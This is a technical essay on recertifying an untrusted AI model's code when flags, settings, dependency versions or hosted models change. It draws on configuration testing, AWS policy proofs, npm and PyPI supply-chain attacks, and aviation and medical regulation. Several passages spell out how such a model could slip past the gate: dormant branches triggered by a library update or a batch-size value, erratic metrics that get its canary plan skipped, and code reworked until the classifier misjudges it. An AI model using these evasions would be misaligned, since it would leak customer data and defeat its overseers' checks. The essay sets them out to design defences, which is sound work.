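The results were less favourable in a second experiment, where automatically generated ctests missed 300 of 1,055 inserted wrong values, or 28%. About a quarter of the missed values had no observable effect because the program corrected or hid the mistake. For the rest, the tests either did not reach the consequences or did not check for them.

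With the slowest tests left out, the method took an average of 2 to 48 minutes to check a configuration file, depending on the system. That delay would be acceptable for most planned edits but too long when reversing a faulty edit during an outage, which is another reason to keep old certificates.

Sun and colleagues also ran ctests on 537 values from 92 configuration files in publicly available software packages, and 85 values failed. Of these, 76 were correct in their original setting but failed because the researchers' server lacked some file or address, or because the tests came from a newer version of the program. Sun and colleagues count these as successful detections of a changed environment or version. These failures also show that a gate should run its tests in an environment that matches production, or it will reject good values and may accept bad ones.

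For a safety policy, the more serious limitation is that ctests mostly detect exceptions, which are errors that stop the program. Of the 62 failures that ctests detected, 58 appeared as exceptions and one as a test that never finished. Only three were found because a test compared the program's behaviour with what it should have been. An export to an outside machine raises no exception, because the export succeeds. The consumer would need tests that check the policy, for example that no test record ever reaches an outside address. It should also write them itself, because a ctest reuses the expected results of an existing test, and the AI model that wrote the exporter may have written that test too.

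*Ctest4J* (2024) turned the approach into a practical framework for Java projects. Google built a separate tool, used by hundreds of its engineers, to test the files that specify how its Borg system runs each job. *Configuration testing for Borg at Google* (2023) explains that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, are usually impractical for configuration because it resembles data more than code.

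### Trials on live machines at Facebook

Tests use artificial inputs, so Facebook also tries configuration edits on machines handling real work. Its configuration system, Configerator, supplies settings to more than 99% of the company's services while they run. In the early days, an engineer might test an edit by applying it to one machine out of twelve, waiting, and comparing that machine's measurements with the others'.

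Facebook then automated this procedure. Each service has a written plan that specifies how many machines to use, how long to wait and which measurements indicate that the service is healthy. When someone proposes an edit, a system called AutoCanary finds the services that it might affect and runs their plans at the same time. AutoCanary blocks the edit if any plan fails.

Finding the affected services was difficult. Service owners first listed the settings each service used, but the lists were often incomplete because a service may rely on a library that reads settings of its own. AutoCanary now records which services read which settings across the company's servers. An activation gate could use such records to help find enabled code. The records would include a read that the producer had hidden from source analysis, but only if the program had already made it, so they would miss a dormant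 function that has never read its setting.

False alarms limit how many plans can run. If each plan sometimes fails for unrelated reasons, and these failures are independent, the chance that a harmless edit gets through is a product:

```
chance that a safe edit passes = p1 × p2 × ... × pn
```

In the company's hypothetical example, three plans together pass a safe edit 86% of the time. Adding three more lowers this to 23%, mostly because one of them passes safe edits only about 30% of the time. Without that plan, the figure rises to 76%.

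Meta measures each plan's reliability by running it repeatedly on a setting that no program reads, so any failure must be a false alarm. AutoCanary skips plans that fail too often. Since it began skipping them, Meta has had one large incident that a skipped plan might have caught.

Because AutoCanary skips unreliable plans, code from an untrusted producer could avoid the check by making its service's measurements erratic. The erratic measurements would look like an ordinary fault. A consumer with a strict safety policy could block edits to such a service until somebody repairs its plan.

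Live trials also expose real users to the edit. Trying a bad `export_host` on just one machine in twelve would send some customers' records outside the company. A live trial can follow the gate's approval, but it can't supply the evidence that an edit meets a policy forbidding even one leak.

### Proving who can read a file

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing, can use proof to check edits to one kind of configuration, the access policies in which customers state who may do what. The policy for a storage *bucket*, a container for files, is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain actions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

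Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe a tool called Zelkova that translates a policy into a logical formula. The formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy permits. In their example, a course keeps an exam and its answers in a bucket. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers:

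```
X:  (who = students    and file = exam)
    or (who = assistants and (file = exam or file = answers))

Y:  file is in the course folder
    and not (who = students and file = answers)
```

Zelkova passes such formulas to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can also prove that none exist. To check whether Y permits everything that X does, the solver looks for a request that satisfies X but not Y. It proves that no such request exists, so Y permits everything X does. To check the reverse, it looks for a request that satisfies Y but not X and finds one, such as a stranger reading the exam. Y also gives the answers to everyone except students.

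A company can also state its requirements by writing a policy that allows the most access it would ever accept. Zelkova then checks that an edited policy permits no more. Some AWS customers had previously searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a user's name. Such a search can miss dangerous policies because it does not account for how the statements combine.

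Most customers will not write their own requirements, so AWS supplies one through *Block Public Access*, a feature they can turn on with one click. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the feature uses a precise definition of "public", under which a policy is public if it grants access to anyone beyond a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users. Network addresses complicate this definition, because a policy that names a range of addresses may appear to trust many parties.

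*Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a 2019 talk by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, says that customers can use Zelkova to avoid creating incorrect policies and to audit existing ones. AWS also lets customers check the effect of a changed bucket policy before they deploy it. This check recertifies the policy at the moment of the edit, with a proof that covers every request the new policy could receive. Zelkova answers 99% of queries in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS services call it many millions of times a day.

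### Why proof works for access policies

The policy language makes this possible because it has no loops or arithmetic. A policy can compare numbers but cannot calculate with them or measure the length of a piece of text, so a formula of moderate size can express everything a policy does. Wildcards still make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known for solving it. Zelkova is practical because most policies people write are much easier to analyze than the worst case.

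It also helps that a policy means the same thing in every customer's account, so AWS had to formalise the language only once, and that a great many customers have the same question, whether outsiders can get in.

Even here, combining policies took about seven more years of experience. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one company's account that asks to read a bucket of photos in another's. The request fails if only the bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account or only Ace's own policy grants access to the bucket. It succeeds if both do, because the bucket's owner has trusted the account and the account has passed its permission on to Ace.

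Zelkova on its own checks one policy at a time. The bucket's policy does not mention Ace, so Zelkova finds that it does not grant Ace access. Anyone who required both policies to grant access would wrongly conclude that Ace cannot read the photos. As with `bulk_export` and `export_host`, the safety of each policy depends on the other. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model of how AWS's authorisation engine combines policies, with Zelkova as a component.

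Their account also shows why the same method does not yet work for arbitrary settings. They could not translate the engine's code directly into logic. The engine is written in a general-purpose language to handle about a billion decisions a second, and the resulting formulas would have been hard for people to understand and for solvers to process. The written documentation was also too imprecise to translate. So they wrote a simplified model that follows the engine's code line by line, then tested the two against each other. The tests revealed unusual cases that led AWS to correct its documentation.

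Zelkova and its successor prove properties of a model of the engine, and AWS relies on testing to check that the model matches the running engine. CrowdStrike's validator also relied on a model, the definitions file, but nobody had tested whether that file matched the sensor. AWS's tests reduce the risk of a mismatch but don't eliminate it.

For an ordinary setting, someone would have to build such a model for each program. The effect of `export_host` depends on how the exporter uses it, and the exporter may contain loops, call libraries and depend on stored data. A solver would need a formula for all of that, and the next patch would make the formula out of date. An AI model could write the formula, but the consumer would then have to verify it too.

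Consumers can verify more by moving the decisions that matter for safety out of ordinary settings and into a small language that a solver can analyze. Network rules are one candidate. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes et al.) describes Tiros, a tool that translates AWS network configurations into logic and checks them against requirements. If the company's network rules permit no route from the exporter to the outside, the value of `export_host` matters much less.

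Where the exporter has to choose the destination itself, the consumer can split verification into two parts. A certificate issued with each version of the program would establish that the exporter obeys its routing rules, whatever they contain. A solver could then check each edit to the rules in a fraction of a second. This design is an inference from the AWS example, and it would be difficult to put into practice because the certificate has to hold for every possible rule file and for code that an untrusted model wrote.

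## Dependency version bumps

Unlike a flag flip or a settings edit, a version bump replaces part of the program, even if it changes only one line of a lockfile, so existing certificates nearly always lapse. The main exception is a proof that assumes only a stated property of the library, such as "sends data only to the host it is given". The consumer can then keep the proof and check only that the new version still has the property.

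Suppose the export feature sends records through a library called `transfer`. If the receiving machine replies with a redirect to another address, version 2 doesn't follow it, but version 3 does by default. Although `export_host` still names an internal machine after the bump, a redirect from that machine can now send records outside, even if nobody has written malicious code.

A bump can also awaken code that was already in the application:

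```
if has_function(transfer, "send_many"):        # exists only from version 3
    transfer.send_many(records, partner_host)
else:
    transfer.send(records, export_host)
```

The first branch is dormant while the company stays on version 2. An AI model could write it in one patch and wait for a routine update. The reviewer of that update sees a new version number and perhaps the library's release notes, which don't mention this branch.

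### Malicious releases in 2025 and 2026

The new code usually comes from a public package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a new version of a package that thousands of projects already depend on. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, a September 2025 alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud that had compromised more than 500 npm packages. The worm searched infected machines for passwords and access keys. Attackers can use such keys to publish more malicious releases, which steal more keys.

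*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's description of the attack on axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. The attackers posed as a company's founder, invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and held a video meeting with what looked like several colleagues. During the meeting he installed a supposedly missing component, which gave them control of his computer. When users reported the malicious releases, the attackers used his account to delete the reports.

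People noticed most of the well-documented cases quickly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the timings for two Python packages. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an attack on Tensorlake, which makes tools for running AI agents.

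| Package | Scale | From publication to first detection or report |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | More than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| telnyx, early 2026 | One widely used package | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | Two malicious versions of a package with over 100 million weekly downloads | About 40 minutes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages | Within 20 minutes |
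| Tensorlake, October 2026 | One package with about 12,000 weekly downloads | About 11 minutes |

Removal took longer. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about two and a half hours and telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes. npm removed the axios releases after just under three hours.

Counts of the damage vary. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis of PyPI's public data that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Both figures are well below PyPI's own. For ChainDrop, a worm that struck npm in August 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports three times as many on the same day. The two billion installs measure how popular the packages normally are, so they are weak evidence of how many machines the worm infected.

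Larger malware totals can also mislead about the risk of version bumps. The security company Sonatype identified more than 450,000 new malicious components in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026). But PyPI notes that most malware on its registry arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and a project that only updates packages it already uses would not normally install those.

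### Finding out what a bump brings in

The malicious axios releases did their damage through a newly added dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, so a reviewer who compared only the old and new axios code could have missed the attack. The gate therefore has to resolve the new version's full dependency graph, including indirect dependencies, and compare it with the graph from before the bump. The comparison would have shown that `plain-crypto-js` was new to the graph and had existed for less than a day.

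The gate then pins each package by digest, so that the build uses exactly the files the gate checked. Many projects don't do this. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack had no pinned version and fetched the latest. An analysis that Willison cites found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM set no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases. PyPI also warns that `pip freeze` records version numbers but no digests, so its output isn't a secure lockfile.

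Installing a package can run malicious code before any application uses it, as happened with LiteLLM, axios and Tensorlake. Tensorlake isolates the AI-written code that its customers run, but developers install its package outside that isolation, on machines that may hold passwords and deployment keys. A gate that installed a new version to test it would run any such malicious code. The gate should first download and unpack the files without running them, then inspect any code that would run at installation, and only then test the package on an isolated machine with no real credentials.

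For a bump, the first activation happens on a developer's computer or a build server, well before deployment, so an activation gate that guards only production comes too late. Switching off installation scripts helps, but the attack on the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX in January 2026 did not need them. The attackers put their code in files that run during normal use of the package, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026). The Python version also contained a remote-control program that started as soon as an application loaded the package.

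### Comparing the package with its source

Only the registry's copies of the dYdX packages contained malware, not the project's source on GitHub. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats LiteLLM as another case in which the published package did not match its source. The axios attackers published their versions without a matching GitHub release, which Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, considers a useful warning sign.

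The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, shows why reviewers need both the source and the published files. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a maintainer, then released a version with a backdoor in February 2024. Most of the hidden code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the instruction that built it into the software appeared only in the archive that the maintainer published for Linux distributors.

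A reviewer of the repository would have found some unreadable test files, which are normal for a compression tool. The repository held dormant code, and building from the archive activated it. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra build instruction, but a reviewer might have dismissed it because such archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first malicious release while investigating why remote logins had become slow.

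Harmless mismatches between a published package and its repository are common. For *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) built Depdive, a tool that compares an update in a registry with the project's repository. Using data from 2021, they ran it on 24,944 recent updates of the most downloaded packages in four registries. About a fifth of the updates contained at least one file that was missing from the repository, and for npm and PyPI the share was about a third. Many of these files had innocent explanations. For example, developers often write in one language and publish an automatic translation into another. A gate that refused every mismatch would therefore block many good updates. It should instead check how each unexplained file was produced, ideally by rebuilding the package from source.

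A signed build record can help with this only if the build itself is sound. The TanStack attackers interfered with the project's automated build service, partly by planting content in its cache, which is the weakness that SLSA describes. They did not steal a publishing token from npm. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the worm involved was the first documented npm malware to carry valid build records at SLSA's Level 3. Because the records were genuine, a consumer that accepted any correctly signed package would have accepted these malicious ones.

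### How much of the new code anyone has reviewed

Depdive also measures how much of each update was reviewed by someone other than its author. It traces each changed line to the commit that introduced it, then checks GitHub for evidence that a second person was involved.

| Registry | Updates with files missing from the repository | Every traceable change reviewed | No traceable change reviewed |
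|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 1.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 34.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI (Python) | 34.3% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 6.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| All four | 20.1% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The test for review was lenient, counting a change as reviewed if one account proposed it and another merged it, whether or not anyone read it closely. The npm figures, however, may be too low, because Depdive cannot trace translated files back to their source. Depdive also failed on about a quarter of the updates that Imtiaz and Williams selected, mostly because the project had not marked which revision became the release.

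These figures are nearly five years old, and the quality of a review depends on the reviewer. They still suggest that consumers cannot assume popular packages have had the kind of scrutiny they give their own code. Some registries have also changed since then. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* (2026) summarises a study by the security company ReversingLabs, which found that malware detections on PyPI fell significantly in 2025 while account protection and publishing controls became stronger.

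### Auditing only the difference

Mozilla's tool cargo-vet lets a company build up reviews of its own for Rust packages, which Rust developers call crates. An auditor can certify a whole version or, in what Mozilla's *Recording Audits* calls a delta, certify that the changes between two versions preserve the relevant properties. The reasoning is a chain:

```
full audit of 1.2.3  +  delta audit from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4   =>   1.2.4 is audited
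```

cargo-vet is a working example of recertification at a version bump. When a developer updates a crate, the tool fails until its records cover the new version, and it suggests the smallest review that would cover it. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, one updated crate needs a review of only 10 changed lines, while a crate with no earlier audit needs a review of all 2,033 lines. Companies can import each other's audits, which spreads the work but means relying on the other company's auditors.

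Mozilla's *Audit Entries* requires the auditor of a delta to establish that the properties still hold, not just that the changes don't obviously break them. That can require reading a lot of unchanged code. When Knight Capital moved its order counter in 2005, the edit may well have looked harmless, but the harm was in Power Peg, which the edit did not touch.

A weakness of cargo-vet is that a company adopting it can exempt the crates it already uses, and developers may then audit changes relative to a version that nobody has examined. Mozilla's *How it Works* acknowledges that this may seem counter-intuitive but argues that it still protects against future attacks. That is true of an attack that arrives entirely in the new version. But an attacker could put dormant code in one release and add the short condition that activates it in the next. If the first release is exempt, an auditor reviewing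 the changes in the second sees only the condition.

The audits also apply only general criteria. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines "safe-to-deploy" to mean that a crate will not introduce a serious security vulnerability into production software exposed to untrusted input. Auditors don't have to review all of the crate's logic. The change to redirects in `transfer` could pass, since libraries of this kind normally follow redirects. Only someone who knows that the company forbids its records from leaving the network would see the problem. The company therefore needs a second audit criterion based on its own safety policy, or a test of the whole application with the new version installed.

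### Comparing capabilities

Google's tool Capslock lists what a package written in Go can do, such as read files, use the network or start other programs. It looks for chains of function calls from the package to privileged operations in Go's standard library (Google, 2023). For a version bump, the useful result is the difference between the old list and the new one. A text-formatting library that gains network access deserves a closer look, even if its code changed very little.

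Capcheck, a tool from git-pkgs, automates this comparison. It stores a baseline list and fails the build if an update adds a capability. According to McClintock and Dethridge's *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, Google also runs Capslock centrally for Go packages and publishes the results, so developers can look up a package before adopting it. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* describes a 2022 supply-chain attack in which one small start-up function could run programs, open files, use the network and change the system's state.

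Capslock assumes that any block of code within a function might run. Google's *Caveats* presents this as a source of false alarms. For example, if a function reads a file only when one of its inputs is true, Capslock reports file access even for callers that always pass false. This assumption is useful for activation, because the report includes what dormant code could do once somebody turned on an ordinary flag. For flags fixed at build time, however, the consumer has to run Capslock once for each build configuration, because it analyses only the files included in the chosen build.

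Capslock cannot analyse code written in C or assembly language, or predict what an outside program will do once started. It reports these as separate capabilities, so the consumer knows which code to check. It does not warn when two parts of a program could write to the same variable at once, although this error can in principle cause any behaviour.

The more basic limit is that capabilities are broad categories. `transfer` already uses the network in version 2, so its capability list stays the same when version 3 starts following redirects. Adding malware to a package like dYdX's, which needs the network to place orders, would also leave the list unchanged. Capability comparison works best on packages that have no reason to do anything sensitive, which includes many dependencies.

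The last step in recertification is to find which new code the application can reach and which of the application's own branches the bump enables, as with `send_many`. The methods for tracing flags also work for a library's functions and defaults. Limiting review to reachable code saves work when the concern is an accidental flaw, because a flaw in a function that nothing calls does little harm. It protects less well against an attacker, who can put malicious code where it will run when the library is installed or loaded. The gate should therefore count all code that runs at those times as reachable.

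### Whether to wait before updating

Other people often find malicious releases within hours, so a consumer can protect itself by waiting before it installs a new version. PyPI recommends this delay, which it calls a *dependency cooldown*, and uses three days in its examples. Developers can set the delay once on their machines, and the installer will ignore any release newer than that. A three-day delay would have kept out every malicious release in the table of incidents above, if the attackers had behaved the same way.

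Cooldowns also delay fixes. When a maintainer announces a vulnerability and releases a fix, attackers learn about the flaw at the same time as users, and users who wait to update remain exposed. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine cooldowns with scanning for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used services that propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default.

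That exemption is sensible, but it gives attackers a reason to make a malicious release look like an urgent fix. The consumer should require a published advisory from someone other than the package's maintainer before it skips the delay. Even then, it should skip only the delay. Resolving the graph, comparing capabilities and inspecting installation scripts take little time, so an urgent update can still go through them.

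Another objection is that if everybody waited, nobody would notice the malware. This is partly right. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom may have found the malware by installing it. But an outside security researcher found the TanStack attack, and researchers who scan new releases don't need ordinary users to install them first. We can't tell from the incidents so far how much universal cooldowns would slow detection, because most users did not wait.

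The incidents also can't show how long the best-hidden malware lasts, since detection times exist only for malware that somebody detected. The malicious code in xz Utils went undetected for about five weeks, so a three-day delay would have made no difference. Many stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the release, so their much longer delays did protect their users. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a campaign that had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. Attackers can also adapt to delays, for instance by keeping a release harmless for its first month.

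A cooldown is worth having because it takes little effort and would have stopped many real attacks. But it is weak evidence for a certificate, because it shows only that nobody has reported a problem yet, not that the new version obeys this consumer's policy.

### When AI agents choose the versions

AI coding agents already make many dependency changes. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar et al., 2026) examines 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed sets of changes) to popular GitHub projects. Agents made 53,277 of these changes and humans made the rest. For each dependency added or updated, the paper checks the chosen version against the vulnerabilities that were public at the time.

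| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated to | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known to be vulnerable at the time | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of those, a safe version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of those, the repair needs a major new version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Dependency changes that fixed vulnerabilities | 826 | 1,975 |

Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while the humans fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The repairs agents left for later were also harder, since upgrading to a major new version is more likely to break existing code. Singla and colleagues call the study preliminary. They do not know whether agents and humans did similar tasks, so part of the gap may reflect the work people gave to agents. Human choices also included a larger share of critical vulnerabilities.

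*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports a more favourable result in its abstract. Of 26,760 pull requests by agents, only 1.3% added a new dependency, and 75% of those specified a version. Singla and colleagues counted individual changes instead, and found that 45% of the agents' changes were additions. Some of the difference might come from a few pull requests with many changes each, or from different ways of identifying a new dependency.

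Neither study looks for deliberate sabotage. But the error rate matters when the producer is untrusted, because an AI model could deliberately choose an old version with a known flaw, and the choice would look like an ordinary mistake. A gate can easily catch this by checking every proposed version against a list of known vulnerabilities. It should also check updates from automated services as strictly as any others. ReversingLabs found that in several incidents in 2025, such services proposed malicious versions to unrelated projects soon after attackers had published them.

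### Replacing a hosted AI model

Some software depends on an AI model that another company runs. Suppose the export feature uses a hosted model to decide which records each partner should receive. If the provider replaces the model, the feature may behave differently even though the customer's source, settings and lockfile have not changed. The customer cannot unpack the new model, compare its code with the old one's or compute its digest. Some providers offer version names that they promise to keep fixed, but the customer cannot verify that they do.

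What remains is to compare behaviour. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, proposes a certificate that would accompany the replacement of a prompt, model, tool or agent in a system that generates code. The method divides the system into stages, such as interpreting a request, generating a program and checking it. Because a model may answer the same request in different ways, each stage produces a range of outputs with different probabilities. At each stage, somebody chooses an *observer*, which determines which outputs count as the same. The certificate then limits how much the probability of any final event A can change:

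```
| P(A) before  -  P(A) after |   <=   e0 + d1 + d2 + ... + dn
```

Here e0 is the difference between the two systems' starting points. Each d is the most that one stage can add to the difference, given inputs that the observer treats as equivalent. If e0 is zero and two stages can add 0.01 and 0.02, the probability of any observable event changes by at most three percentage points.

What the certificate can detect depends on the observer. Priami's demonstration runs six small programs, most of them meant to sort a list, on 121 short lists each. One program returns a sorted copy, and another sorts the original list in place. An observer can distinguish these two only if it checks the original list as well as the returned value. In the export example, an observer that checks only whether an export succeeded would miss a change in where the records went.

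The bound also depends on measurements. The consumer has to call the model many times while keeping the model version, context, settings and tools fixed, and the calls have to be statistically independent. A hosted service may break these conditions without anyone noticing, for example by reusing stored answers or updating the model halfway through. Priami gives a formula for the number of calls, which comes to about 30,000 for each input with five output categories, one pair of inputs to compare, 95% confidence and an error of at most five percentage points.

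Priami's proof of the bound compares different inputs to the same stage. When the model itself is replaced, the consumer also has to limit how far the old and new models' outputs differ on every input that might occur. The mathematics extends easily to this case, and Priami checked an inequality of this kind in 10,000 random trials without finding an exception. Measuring the difference is harder, because a new model may misbehave only on inputs that the tests leave out. A change of up to three percentage points is also far too much for a policy that forbids even one leak.

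GenOS offers a stronger guarantee when the system accepts a program only after a sound checker has shown that it meets its specification. As in Necula and Lee's arrangement, the guarantee then holds whichever model wrote the program, so a consumer that demands proofs can change models without recertifying the new one. Priami notes that if the evidence consists of tests, the guarantee is usually only probabilistic. The export feature's hosted model could have similar protection if ordinary code checked every destination the model chose.

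So far GenOS is a theory with a small demonstration. Priami did not test it on any language model, but the paper describes a procedure for doing so.

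## Deciding which activations need a new certificate, and what it costs

The checks range from a quick look-up in a certificate's scope to reading everything a new library version brings in. Running the slowest check on every activation would bring most companies to a halt, so the gate needs a rule for choosing which check to run.

### A rule with three outcomes

One possible rule asks three questions in order:

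```
1. Does a valid certificate's scope contain the new configuration?
       yes              ->  reuse the certificate
2. Could the enabled code gain authority, or does the change touch the safety policy?
       yes, or unknown  ->  full recertification
3. Is there an automatic check for this kind of change, and does it pass?
       yes              ->  issue a certificate for the new configuration
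       no               ->  full recertification
```

*Authority* here means what code can do outside itself: which data it can read, which machines it can contact, which programs it can start and which permissions it can change. Full recertification means producing new evidence that all the enabled code obeys the whole policy under the resulting configuration. For most companies that involves people reading code, but a machine-checked proof that the code obeys the whole policy would also be enough.

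Applied to the export feature, the rule gives results like these:

| Change | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on `bulk_export` with an internal host, under a certificate for "flag off, or host internal" | Reuse | The scope already contains the new configuration |
| Cut the batch size from 500 records to 400, under a certificate that names only 500 | Automatic check | The same code sends the same records to the same place |
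| Move the `transfer` library from version 2 to version 3 | Full recertification | Redirects give the code new destinations |
| Add a machine to the list that defines "internal" | Full recertification | The edit changes what the policy permits |

The scope question comes first because a gain in authority doesn't matter if someone has already shown that the result obeys the policy. If no one has, the authority question must come before the automatic check. Otherwise a change that adds authority could be accepted because it passed a few tests that hardly exercised that authority.

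### Who decides which outcome applies

A wrong answer to the second question defeats the rule, because the change then gets a check designed for something less dangerous. Suppose the AI model's exporter contains this:

```
if batch_size > 450:
    send(records, export_host)
else:
    send(records, backup_host)        # names an outside machine
```

Cutting the batch size to 400 now sends records outside. A gate that classifies changes by setting name would run the tests for batch handling, which might not check the destination. A gate that classifies changes by effect would have to trace the number to the branch, and the branch to the second host. That analysis can miss things, so the automatic check should always include the consumer's own tests of the safety policy, however harmless the change looks.

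The usual error rate is a poor measure of this danger. A classifier that misjudges one ordinary change in a hundred might be good enough to guard against accidents, but a producer that can run or predict the classifier can keep rewriting its code until it finds a version the classifier misjudges.

For the same reason, the code producer should not classify its own change. Its description can still be useful, as long as it can only move the change to a stricter check. If the model labels a flag "needs security review", the gate should require that review, but the label "cosmetic" should have no effect. The classification rules need the same protection as the gate's other settings.

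### Aviation: testing the "on" state before delivery

Regulated industries have faced the same choice for much longer, although with developers they mostly trust. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it in Advisory Circular 20-115D as an acceptable way to obtain approval, though not the only one.

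DO-178C distinguishes *dead code*, which exists through a development error and serves no requirement, from *deactivated code*, which developers left dormant on purpose. Developers normally have to remove dead code. They may keep deactivated code, but they must develop it to the same objectives as active code. If no approved configuration runs it, they must also show by analysis and testing that it cannot run by accident. If an approved configuration does run it, for example when a wiring pin selects an option, they must set up that configuration and test the code in it. The design must also prevent anyone from selecting an unapproved configuration by accident.

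An airline can select an approved option years later without verifying the software again, because the developers tested the "on" state before delivery. An unapproved combination is a design change and needs separate approval. Under such rules, Knight Capital would have had to remove Power Peg or show that no order could reach it.

In DO-178C, a configuration file that influences the software without modifying the executable code is a *parameter data item*. Developers may verify a new file separately from the program if they have tested that the program handles every file with the permitted structure and attributes and copes with files that lack them. They must also be able to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. If they can't meet these conditions, they must verify the program and the file together.

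This splits the work in the same way as certifying the exporter for any routing rules and then quickly checking each new rule file. CrowdStrike's sensor would have failed the first condition because it could not handle every rule that its definitions file allowed. Aviation thus provides a precedent for requiring separate evidence for data. But that evidence consists mostly of tests and reviews against written requirements, which would not necessarily expose a trigger that a developer had hidden.

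### Medical devices: approving a procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) announced its final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for devices with AI functions. A plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new marketing application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

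Outside a plan, a change to a cleared device generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. This applies whether or not anyone edited source code. That suits AI functions, because retraining can change a device's behaviour by altering its learned parameters without changing the surrounding program.

A plan approves a procedure, so it can cover values that nobody knows yet. For the export feature, a similar plan might let operators add a destination if the network team confirms that the company owns the machine and a test export reaches only that machine. The certificate would then cover any destination that passes those steps. This is probably the most practical way to handle settings with too many possible values to list.

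The arrangement depends on who carries out the steps. A device manufacturer runs its own validation and keeps records that the FDA can inspect. If an untrusted model ran the test export and reported the result, it could use the plan to get around the gate, so the consumer's own systems must do both.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: whether the risk was foreseen

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected products sold in the EU. Most of its obligations take effect on 11 December 2027. After a *substantial modification*, the law treats a product as new and requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it.

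In March 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance with an example very close to a feature flag. A manufacturer sells a system that monitors a production line and contains automated controls that are switched off. The original risk assessment explicitly covers turning them on, including the security risks and safeguards such as an operator override. When the manufacturer later enables the controls along with those safeguards, the modification is not substantial. The example implies that turning on the controls could have required a new assessment if the original had ignored them.

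Two other examples in the draft show that even a small change can be substantial. One adds a "remember me" button that stores login tokens on the user's device, and the other lets users export detailed logs, which the product stores unencrypted. The Commission treats both as substantial because the manufacturer had not assessed the new risks.

The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's reading of that text, a change's effect decides the matter, and neither the version number nor the amount of code does. Schutzwerk recommends reviewing before each release which interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies have changed. The Commission's draft suggests four questions for software updates, and a gate could use them to classify activations:

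- Does the change open a new route for an attack, such as an interface or an outside dependency?
- Does it make a new kind of attack possible?
- Does it make a known attack more likely, for example by weakening a safeguard?
- Does it make a known attack more harmful, or harder to detect or recover from?

Manufacturers also don't have to rerun tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance. In the draft, the Commission makes whoever makes the change responsible for showing which parts are unaffected. For code from an untrusted model, the consumer would have to take over that responsibility.

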